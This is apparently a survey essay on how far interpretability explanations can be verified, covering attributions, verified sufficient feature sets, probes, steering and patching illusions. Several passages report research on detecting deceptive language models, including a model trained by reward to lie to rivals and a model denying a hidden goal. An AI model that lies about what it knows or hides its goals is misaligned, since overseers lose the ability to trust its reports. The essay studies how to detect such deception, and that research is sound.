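# How much interpretability explanations can say while remaining verifiable

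## What it means for an explanation to be expressive and to be verifiable

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes between its input and its output. A large language model learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes down the rules it ends up following, so reading its code does not reveal why it gave a particular answer. Some interpretability tools score each word of the input by how much it influenced the answer. Others attach a human label to a pattern in the network's internal state, or map the parts behind one behaviour as a wiring diagram. The newest tools produce explanations in ordinary English.

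Tools such as natural language autoencoders (NLAs) explain a model's internal states in English. An NLA is a pair of language models, one that turns an internal state into text and one that turns the text back into an internal state. A paragraph of text can describe a plan or a suspicion, which a list of scores cannot. The usual objection is that this expressiveness makes such tools less trustworthy, and some critics argue that trust in any interpretability tool should fall as its complexity rises. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) accept much of this criticism of their own method. The model that writes the text could draw its own inferences and describe structure that the internal state does not contain, which simpler tools presumably have less capacity to do.

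Expressiveness is the range of different claims a method can make about a network, where a claim is a single statement that could be true or false. Verifiability is a property of each individual claim, and depends on whether some procedure exists that would show the claim to be true or false and on how strong that procedure is. An expressive method can therefore yield a claim that is easy to check, and a very simple tool can lead a researcher to an explanation that nobody can check.

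### Reading a network and interfering with it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result back, so every token position keeps a running total. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the vector at one layer and one token position an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token. The target model is the network under study.

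The simplest reading tool is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations from texts that have some property and texts that lack it, then fits a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold. A probe can find only properties that researchers already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labeled texts. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. People or language models then label the directions, typically by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly. A transcoder is similar but predicts the activation that the next layer produces, so it can stand in for a piece of the computation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress that descriptions of components are hypotheses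 at first, and they regret that researchers have often presented them as conclusions.

Probes, SAEs and transcoders only read a model's activations. A researcher can also intervene by changing something inside the model while it runs and watching the output. Ablation deletes an activation or a component, often by setting it to zero. Patching replaces an activation with its value from another run. For example, a researcher can insert activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and see whether the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome". Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation to push the model's behaviour one way.

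All of this is easier to follow in a network small enough to check by hand. Suppose that a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and a single unit

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. The network's output is h itself. Only four inputs exist:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | h | Both on? | Inputs agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
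| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | no | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

Ablating h makes the output 0 everywhere, which changes only the last row. Patching the value of x₁ from a run on (1,1) into a run on (0,1) raises the output from 0 to 1. Steering h up by 1 on the input (0,1) has the same effect, as if both inputs were on.

### What each kind of explanation can state

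An attribution scores the parts of an input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a common method, which replaces one part of the input with a stand-in for "absent" and records how far the output drops. If 0 stands for absent, then on the input (1,1), removing x₁ takes the output from 1 to 0, and so does removing x₂. Each input therefore scores 1, meaning that both mattered equally.

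It is possible to count exactly how much this settles. There are sixteen ways to assign an on/off output to the four inputs, and the two scores rule out fourteen of them. What remains is the true function and one other, the function that switches on whenever the inputs agree. No attribution at (1,1) can tell these two apart, because they differ only at (0,0) and the recipe never visits (0,0) from there. (A second attribution, taken at (0,1), would do it.)

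A concept claim attaches a meaning to a unit or a direction, such as "h stands for both inputs being on." This claim does separate the two remaining functions. What a concept claim can express still depends on the available vocabulary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that SAEs limit an interpretation to a weighted sum of items from a fixed dictionary, while free text isn't limited to a fixed list.

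A circuit claim describes the mechanism. In this example, the circuit claim is that the unit adds the inputs, subtracts 1 so that a single active input is not enough, replaces any negative result with 0, and passes the result to the output. The concept claim does not specify these steps. A unit that multiplied its two inputs would give the same four outputs and also fit the concept claim, but it would have no subtraction to remove. The circuit claim therefore makes predictions that the concept claim does not. Deleting the −1 should raise the output on (0,1) to 1, and deleting the ReLU should lower the output on (0,0) to −1.

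English can express everything above and a good deal more. Consider three sentences that a free-text tool might produce about the unit:

- "It detects that both inputs are on."
- "It detects that the inputs agree."
- "It is cautious."

These explanations differ greatly in what they rule out, even though they are grammatically similar and a reader who had not seen the table might find any of them reasonable. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the word "precision" for the degree to which an explanation concentrates its predictions and so rules out other possibilities. "Both inputs are on" fits only one of the sixteen functions. "The inputs agree" also fits only one, though it is the wrong one, and "cautious" fits all sixteen. So we can't judge how much a given sentence rules out from the expressiveness of the method that produced it.

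### Four grades of support

The strongest support a claim can have is a formal proof that a precisely stated property holds for every input in a stated set. For the toy unit, the proof takes one line. The unit is active only if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, and with on/off inputs that happens only at (1,1). This proof doesn't cover inputs that can take any value between 0 and 1. In that case, (0.6, 0.6) would give h = 0.2, and the unit would be active with neither input fully on. Proofs also become harder as the number of inputs grows. Two on/off inputs can be checked case by case, but a hundred have about 10³⁰ combinations, so a proof needs a shortcut based on the network's structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi single out compact proofs, which use an understanding of the mechanism to find such shortcuts, as a promising approach.

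The next test is causal. Researchers change an activation or a component and check whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, take as their benchmark an experiment on Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and researchers suspected that it used an internal representation of Texas to get there. When they suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence because the model could easily have given a different answer. Šekrst and Geld require every check to be able to refute the explanation, because otherwise passing it is no evidence that the explanation is true.

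Madsen and colleagues make the same idea quantitative. The explanation must predict how much an intervention will change the output, to within a stated tolerance. The researcher checks the prediction by carrying out the intervention and measuring the change.

A causal test supports only the claim whose prediction it tests, and this is easy to forget with ablation. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a paper on describing neurons in words, points out that setting a neuron to zero shows that the model relies on it, but not whether the description of the neuron is right. Zeroing the toy unit while the input is (1,1) makes the output vanish, as one would expect whether the unit detects that both inputs are on or that they agree. Madsen and colleagues give a subtler case, in which a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. Predictions about the effects of editing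 the variable can all come true even though the label is incomplete.

A predictive test checks, without intervention, whether the claim correctly predicts activations or behaviour on new inputs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies one to descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. It counts two types of error, which are cases where the description predicts activity and the neuron is inactive, and cases where the description predicts no activity and the neuron is active. The description "days of the week" produced both. Its neuron responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence, but it did not respond to a sentence about Thursday, and it did respond to one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Counted the same way, "it detects that the inputs agree" is wrong on one of the four input pairs, (0,0).

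A test can reveal that error only if its data include (0,0). On the other three inputs, the sentence makes the same correct predictions as the true one. This is a general weakness of predictive tests, since a description that merely correlates with the right one will pass until the data change.

Another weakness, which more data cannot fix, is that a probe can find information the network does not use. Suppose the toy network has a spare unit, k = x₁, that feeds into nothing. A probe on k will read the state of x₁ with perfect accuracy, but ablating k will change nothing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between present and used information to refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If some activations predict refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but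 not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. This evidence does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold against new ways of tricking the model.

The weakest grade is plausibility, where the only thing in a claim's favour is that it sounds right to a person.

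### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the target model computes, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that the two should be kept strictly apart, and that human judgement of an explanation's quality therefore cannot count as evidence of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the risk with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false account of the reasons behind it.

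An explanation can help people make better decisions without being accurate, so usefulness is no better a test of accuracy than persuasiveness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical tool that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the model more when it was right and do better at their task, even though the highlights would bear no relation to how the model reached its answers.

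Expert scrutiny is not a safe substitute either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recall two published analyses of how a network solved the same algorithmic task. Both looked like valid explanations, but they proposed incompatible mechanisms.

Faithfulness is hard to measure directly. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary by task or model. The thesis describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

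### One input or all of them

A claim also has a scope, and the same words can be true at one scope and false at another. "The output is 1 because both inputs are on" describes a single run, while "the unit detects that both inputs are on" describes every run. One counterexample refutes a general claim, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that establishing one may take a very large number of examples, or even the entire input space. They expect that a determined critic will find a counterexample to almost any method, because an explanation is nearly always a simplification. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and in which region of the input space, rather than whether it is faithful. By that standard, "it detects that the inputs agree" accurately describes the toy unit as long as at least one input is on.

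An average over many inputs may not describe any one of them. The toy network's mean output over its four inputs is 0.25, but it never outputs 0.25. For real models, Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which a circuit, the set of components thought to carry out a task, matched the full model well on average over the task but poorly on individual examples. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction for interventions. A change that raises the refusal rate over a set of prompts would not necessarily have caused a refusal on the one prompt where the model misbehaved, and a finding about that prompt does not carry over to others without further assumptions.

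### Turning a sentence into a prediction

The same procedure can now be applied to the three sentences about the toy unit. "It detects that both inputs are on" translates into the claim that h is above zero exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. All four rows of the table confirm this, which here amounts to a proof. "It detects that the inputs agree" translates into the claim that h is above zero exactly when x₁ equals x₂. The row (0,0) refutes this claim. The sentence is false, but it is specific enough for a single observation to refute it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require this kind of falsifiability of any valid explanation of a network's mechanism.

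"It is cautious" has no such translation, so no row of the table, no ablation and no patch counts as evidence for or against it.

"Cautious" could be translated into a testable claim in several ways. It might mean that the unit stays at zero unless both inputs are on, which is true but repeats the first explanation. It might mean that the unit is active on fewer than half of the inputs, which is also true, but equally true of four other functions among the sixteen. Or it might mean that the unit stays at zero when the inputs disagree, which is true of both the real unit and the agreement detector. These claims differ in how much they say, and the original sentence gives no reason to choose among them. Testing any one of them would support that claim, but not the suggestion that something inside the network is weighing risks.

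Šekrst and Geld propose scoring descriptions of real models in a similar way, giving credit in proportion to how many of their predictions about interventions come true. A sentence such as "the model suspects that it is being tested", like "it is cautious", can't be checked until someone states what should follow from it, for instance that signs of the suspicion will become rarer as the prompts become more realistic.

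## Attributions: proving which parts of an input decide an output

An attribution can express very little. On the toy unit, its two scores could not distinguish "both inputs are on" from "the inputs agree". Even so, attributions are often hard to check, because it is unclear what would make one false. People also regularly read more into the scores than the calculation supports.

### How gradients and Shapley values assign scores

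The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is the list of slopes ∂S/∂xᵢ for an output S(x). Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. For an image classifier the parts are pixels, and researchers display the slopes as a heat map called a saliency map. For example, the toy unit h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has a slope of 1 for both inputs at (1,1). At (0,0) both slopes are 0, because a small change in either input does not switch the ReLU on.

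A slope of zero therefore doesn't mean that an input is unimportant. Integrated gradients tries to fix this. It starts from a baseline input x̄ that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input and averages the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

With (0,0) as the baseline and (1,1) as the input, both of the toy unit's slopes are 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, so each coordinate scores ½.

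Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one raises the output, and averages over all possible orders. In the toy unit, the first input added raises the output by 0 and the second by 1, so each input again scores ½. Real models have too many orders to try, so the general-purpose version of SHAP, the best-known Shapley tool, samples some combinations of inputs and fits a simpler model to the results. The newsletter post *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* warns that the resulting bar chart describes the simpler model and doesn't show where that model differs from the original.

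Integrated gradients and Shapley values are "complete", meaning that their scores add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline. The removal scores in the previous section were 1 and 1, which add up to 2 rather than to that difference, so they are not complete. Each method correctly computes a different quantity, and a user still has to work out what that quantity implies about the model.

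### Sanity checks and impossibility theorems

For some years researchers judged saliency maps largely by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests to replace visual judgement. In the first, they replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

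The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, passed the weight-randomization test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during backpropagation, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its signed scores lost their correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, yet a person could still make out the bird in the picture. This is because the method multiplies by the input, so the input's shape shows in the map whatever the network does.

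A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), also found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified produce different maps when the weights are randomised. Researchers still run the test on new models, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It is a weak test, though, because a map can depend on the weights and still mislead its readers.

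*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. The paper shows that a positive score from these methods doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the feature is irrelevant, though users tend to assume both.

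A model with a single input is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness then forces the score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between. Consider three models:

- f(x) = 1
- f(x) = |2x − 1|
- f(x) = 2 − |2x − 1|

All three equal 1 at both ends, so all three get a score of zero. Near x = 1, however, the first is flat, the second is rising and the third is falling.

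The general theorem treats the user as someone running a hypothesis test. Pick any two ways a model might behave near an input, such as rising and falling, and let the user guess which is true from the attribution alone. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case rates of correct answers when the second behaviour holds and when the first does. A coin flip already achieves equality. The theorem needs a class of models rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks do, and a baseline that reaches outside the neighbourhood in question.

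This result covers the worst case, and trained networks could be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was near chance. For small enough changes, the gradient is provably reliable because it measures the output's local rate of change. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For a test of whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, about 20,000 runs give over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change faster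 than a known rate.

Rankings have a further problem when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order. If income and debt ratio carry much the same information, equally good models will rank them in opposite orders, and one fixed ranking can't match both. SHAP rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets surveyed. Averaging over 25 or more retrained models stabilises the ranking, but some features are then reported as tied. The instability matters a great deal to a lender who tells a customer that income was the main reason for a refusal, but less to someone studying one fixed model, because each ranking may describe its own network correctly.

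### Sufficient sets

The advice to fix the question first leads to a different kind of explanation, which is a claim from the start. Let f(x) be the class that a model predicts for an input x, and let S be a set of features. S is sufficient if the prediction stays the same for every allowed value of the features outside S:

for all x̃ in B(x): f(x_S ; x̃_rest) = f(x)

Here B(x) is the set of allowed inputs, usually those in which every feature is within some ε of its value in x. The input (x_S ; x̃_rest) takes the features in S from x and the rest from x̃. The set of all features is always sufficient, so the interesting sufficient sets are small ones.

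Checking a set of features requires a verifier, a program that either proves that no allowed input changes the prediction or finds a counterexample that does. The usual search starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time, using the verifier after each attempt to check whether the features still fixed are enough.

Take a small loan classifier whose inputs can be anything from 0 to 1:

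score = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1) − 0.5

It approves the loan when the score is positive. The middle term is the toy unit from the previous section. Roughly, an applicant needs either a guarantor (x₁) or both a steady income (x₂) and a clean record (x₃). This applicant has all three, so the input is (1,1,1) and the score is 1.5. A freed feature may take any value from 0 to 1.

The search first tries to free x₁. With x₂ and x₃ fixed at 1, the middle term is exactly 1, so the score must lie between 0.5 and 1.5. That is a proof, and it covers infinitely many inputs at once. The remaining steps go as follows:

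| Feature to free | Features still fixed | Lowest possible score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂, x₃ | 0.5 | free it |
| x₂ | x₃ | −0.5, at (0,0,1) | keep it |
| x₃ | x₂ | −0.5, at (0,1,0) | keep it |

The explanation is {x₂, x₃}, meaning that income and record guarantee approval regardless of the guarantor. It is minimal, because removing either feature loses the guarantee, but it is not the smallest. A search in the opposite order frees x₃ and x₂ but cannot free x₁, so it returns {x₁}, which is also sufficient. Finding a minimal set takes about one query per feature, whereas finding the smallest can take exponentially many on a general network.

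### FAVEX and the cost of a proof

Each query is also hard to answer. When the verifier's bounds are too loose to settle it, the verifier picks a ReLU, splits the problem into two cases, with the ReLU on or off, and bounds each separately. The number of cases can double with every split, so in practice users set a time limit. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) reports that researchers could compute provably minimal sets only for networks with roughly 20 to 60 ReLUs.

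The FAVEX algorithm saves time in several ways. It first orders the features by how little each can do alone to change the decision, so that the ones that are easy to free come early. It tries to free large batches and halves a batch when the proof fails. Once the proof fails for a single feature, it switches to one feature at a time, because further large batches are unlikely to succeed. It also keeps the case splits from one query as a starting point for the next. When it looks for a counterexample, it starts from the input that has come closest to changing the decision so far and varies only the newly freed feature.

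The larger change is to the definition. Under the old one, a feature stays in the explanation if the verifier runs out of time, just as it does if the verifier finds a counterexample. On a network with 230,000 ReLUs, this produced large explanations made up entirely of timeouts. FAVEX sorts features into three groups:

- invariants, which the verifier has proved can all vary together without changing the prediction
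- counterfactuals, for which it has found an input that changes the prediction
- unknowns, for which it ran out of time

It also lets the unknowns vary in later queries. This widens the search and makes counterexamples much easier to find, but it weakens what a counterfactual means, since the prediction may flip only when the unknowns change too. In a nine-feature example from De Palma and colleagues, one feature is an invariant under the old procedure and a counterfactual under the new one. The new procedure still proves that the counterfactuals and unknowns together form a sufficient set, but because of the timeouts, it doesn't establish whether all of them are needed.

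The gains are large on small networks. For a traffic-sign classifier with 100 ReLUs, the average time for a standard explanation fell from 477 seconds with an earlier batch search to 30 seconds. On convolutional networks, the speed-ups over the better of two older strategies reached 79%, but were only about 5% on one benchmark. The largest network had 17 million parameters, and its developers had trained it to be easy to verify. Explaining one handwritten digit took about 74 minutes, compared with four hours under the old definition, and explaining one small colour photograph took 109 minutes.

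The explanations for the digits were not very concise either. Averaged over three images, they contained 457 of the 784 pixels, including 207 counterfactuals. The other pixels are irrelevant only for changes of up to ε, which here was a quarter of the brightness range.

### Smaller networks and simpler ones

Another way to reduce the computation is to verify a much smaller network in place of the original. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) build one by merging neurons that behave alike. It outputs a range instead of a single number, and the range always contains the original network's output, so a set that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If a set fails on the small network, it may still be sufficient for the original, so the algorithm restores some neurons and tries again.

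*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate bounds to free many features at once. It bounds the combined effect of a group of features and frees the group only if that effect cannot overturn the prediction. Checking each feature separately would not be safe. In the loan classifier, x₁ and x₂ can each vary alone, but if both fall to 0 the applicant is refused. On one traffic-sign network, FAME found sets of 322 features on average in 7.4 seconds, while the leading earlier method took 185 seconds to find sets of 338. Because the bounds are approximate, FAME's sets can be larger than necessary. On a digit classifier, a final pass with an exact verifier reduced the average set from 122 pixels to 114. FAME also produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a deeper image network, though the bounds loosen as depth grows.

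A more radical option is to build models that are easy to explain. A neural additive model runs a small network on each feature and adds up the results, so features never interact. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use this to calculate separately how far each feature could push the prediction towards flipping. They sort the features by that amount, then use binary search to find the smallest sufficient set. On a breast cancer dataset, the average set had 4 features and took 36 seconds to find, compared with nearly 17 features and over ten minutes for the standard search. On a credit-scoring dataset, the sets were again smaller, but the method was slower.

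They also tested explanations found without proofs, replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples and then checking the results formally. Only 31% of the explanations were sufficient on one credit dataset and 25% on another. The sampled sets were smaller than the proven ones and took seconds to find, so a user who saw only the two sets might well have preferred the insufficient one.

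Additive models lose accuracy, however, because many predictions depend on combinations of features, as the loan classifier's does on x₂ and x₃. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues proved in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) that even interactions among a small, fixed number of features make finding the smallest set as hard, in the worst case, as it is for a general network. They also give efficient algorithms for when the interactions are sparse, or when the explanation must meet a stricter standard of sufficiency that lets each component be checked separately.

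These methods are still far from working on large language models. FAVEX handles feed-forward ReLU networks, and De Palma and colleagues note that applying it to text may require substantial changes because words, unlike pixels, don't vary continuously.

### What the proof leaves unsaid

Suppose that the obstacles of scale disappeared. The proof for the loan applicant would still establish only that income and record together guarantee approval. Compare a second classifier:

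score = 0.5 − |x₂ − x₃|

The second classifier approves anyone whose income and record values nearly match. For the applicant (1,1,1), fixing x₂ and x₃ again guarantees approval, and freeing either one breaks the guarantee. The set {x₂, x₃} is therefore a minimal sufficient explanation of both classifiers, and the proof is equally sound for each. Yet the first approves this applicant because both values are high, and the second because they are equal. The second would also approve someone with no income and a terrible record. To tell the two classifiers apart, an explanation has to describe what the network represents or how it combines its inputs, which a list of inputs can't do.

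## Concept vectors and sparse features: testing what a direction stands for

Many researchers examine a network's activations to find out what it represents. A concept vector is a direction v in activation space that supposedly represents a concept. The dot product v·a measures how far an activation a extends along v, and researchers read a high value as a sign that the concept is present.

"This direction represents deception" sounds like one claim, but it contains three:

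- The activations carry information about deception along this direction.
- The model uses that information to produce its output.
- "Deception" is the right label, as opposed to "false statement", "role-play" or something else that often accompanies deception.

Researchers use probes to test whether information about a concept is present in a model's activations, and ablation or steering to test whether the model uses that information. To test a direction's label, they use the label to predict how the direction will behave on new inputs. Success on one test is weak evidence for the other claims, and any of the tests can give misleading results.

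### What a successful probe has found

A probe is a trained model, so it may have learned the task on its own instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to recover each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kinds of probe on those tags. ELMo could not have learned the random tags in training, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them.

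| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it did nearly as well on random tags, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing accuracy on real and random tags can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than its second on the real tags, but the gap between real and random accuracy was 5.4 points larger for the second layer.

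Another control, similar to the weight-randomization test for saliency maps, is to apply the same method to a model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports such a test on BERT, another early language model. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. A simple probe on the activations of the randomly weighted BERT still did better than chance at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, presumably because even random layers pass on some information about the words in the input. The paper recommends comparing the results of any interpretability method with this kind of baseline.

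Neither control shows which information the probe has found. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a model knows a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a researcher who fits a probe only on those trials can't know which of the two it detects.

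The difference appears on rival trials. Jayabahu tested a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that had learned from rewards to lie to every rival. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On rival trials, the ally-only probe scored 0.006, which is almost perfectly backwards. A probe that detected the required answer would also score this low, so the score doesn't show that the model had hidden or erased the truth. A new probe fitted on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit with a score of 1.000. This shows that the truth was still there, although the new probe had more training data and may simply read a retained copy of the prompt, which states the bit.

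Validating a probe on honest examples doesn't establish what its direction stands for. On one Llama model, two probes were perfect on ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

Broader training data helps in practice. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of scenarios. They aimed to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false, and avoided the label "deception" because it usually implies intent. They counted a model as believing a statement if, for example, the conversation contained clear evidence for it or the model affirmed it once the pressure to lie was gone. In one test, two models gave identical denials of having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. No monitor that reads only the text could tell the denials apart, but the probe did so with an AUROC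 of 0.995.

That probe is a small transformer that takes input from many layers and tokens, so its success doesn't show that any single direction stands for falsehood. The evidence suggests that deception more generally doesn't correspond to a single direction either. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best universal linear probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108.

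### Steering needs something to compare with

A probe cannot show that the model uses what the probe finds, so researchers also intervene on the model, for example by ablating a direction to see whether behaviour changes. Ablation can miss a direction that matters, because large networks often have redundant parts that take over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this redundancy as a basic problem for causal methods, since several mechanisms may each be enough to produce the same behaviour.

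Steering has the opposite problem, which is that a large enough push in almost any direction will change something. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests a common recipe called contrastive activation addition. It averages the difference between activations on examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't, then adds the result to new activations. The experiments compare these vectors with three kinds of control:

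- random vectors of the same length
- vectors computed from the same examples after shuffling the labels
- vectors scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts just as much

The real vectors shifted behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just the size of the intervention. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't establish that the vector is the model's own, unique representation of the behaviour.

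*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards or away from social events and compared the chosen direction with a random one. The random direction lowered the measured rate by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The chosen direction had much larger effects, but without the comparison, an effect of seven points could easily have been mistaken for a real finding.

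Comparing a vector only with random ones is also too weak a test. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors that were meant to represent tasks. On a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four comparison vectors ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. On a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.544, which was higher than a random vector (0.175) but lower than three structured comparison vectors (0.612 to 0.665). A comparison with the random vector alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that the intended vector's effect was specific to the task.

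The same paper kept the task fixed but changed which output label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new mapping, but the effect of steering did not reverse. This suggests that the vector pushed the models towards particular output words rather than the task itself.

### A patch that works through an unused path

Patching looks safer than steering because the new values come from a real run of the model. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that it can still mislead when a researcher patches only one direction of an activation. Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

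h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal. The unit h₁ changes with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The unit h₂ would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input, so it is dormant.

We now patch a run on x = 1 with the value from a run on x = 5, along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂. The activations, (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), differ along v by 4/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The hidden activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

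A patch on h₃ would have produced the same output, although v doesn't involve h₃. Patching along v carries variation from h₁, which normally doesn't affect the output, into h₂, which is normally zero. Ablation gives the same false positive. Removing the v component from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to" with "Mary". The model does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that the layer 8 MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, contributed almost nothing to this. But an optimiser found a direction inside that MLP that appeared to carry the position of the names, and patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%.

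Two checks revealed the problem. First, patching the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, strengthened the correct preference by 8%. Second, at least 2,304 of the activation's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output, and when the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell to 13.5%. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream had an effect of 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference, and its effect was still 127.5% after the same removal.

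In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the removal check also rejects correct answers. In the three-unit network, applying the check to h₃ reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8. This happens because a change in h₂ could cancel part of a change in h₃, and the check counts that part as disconnected.

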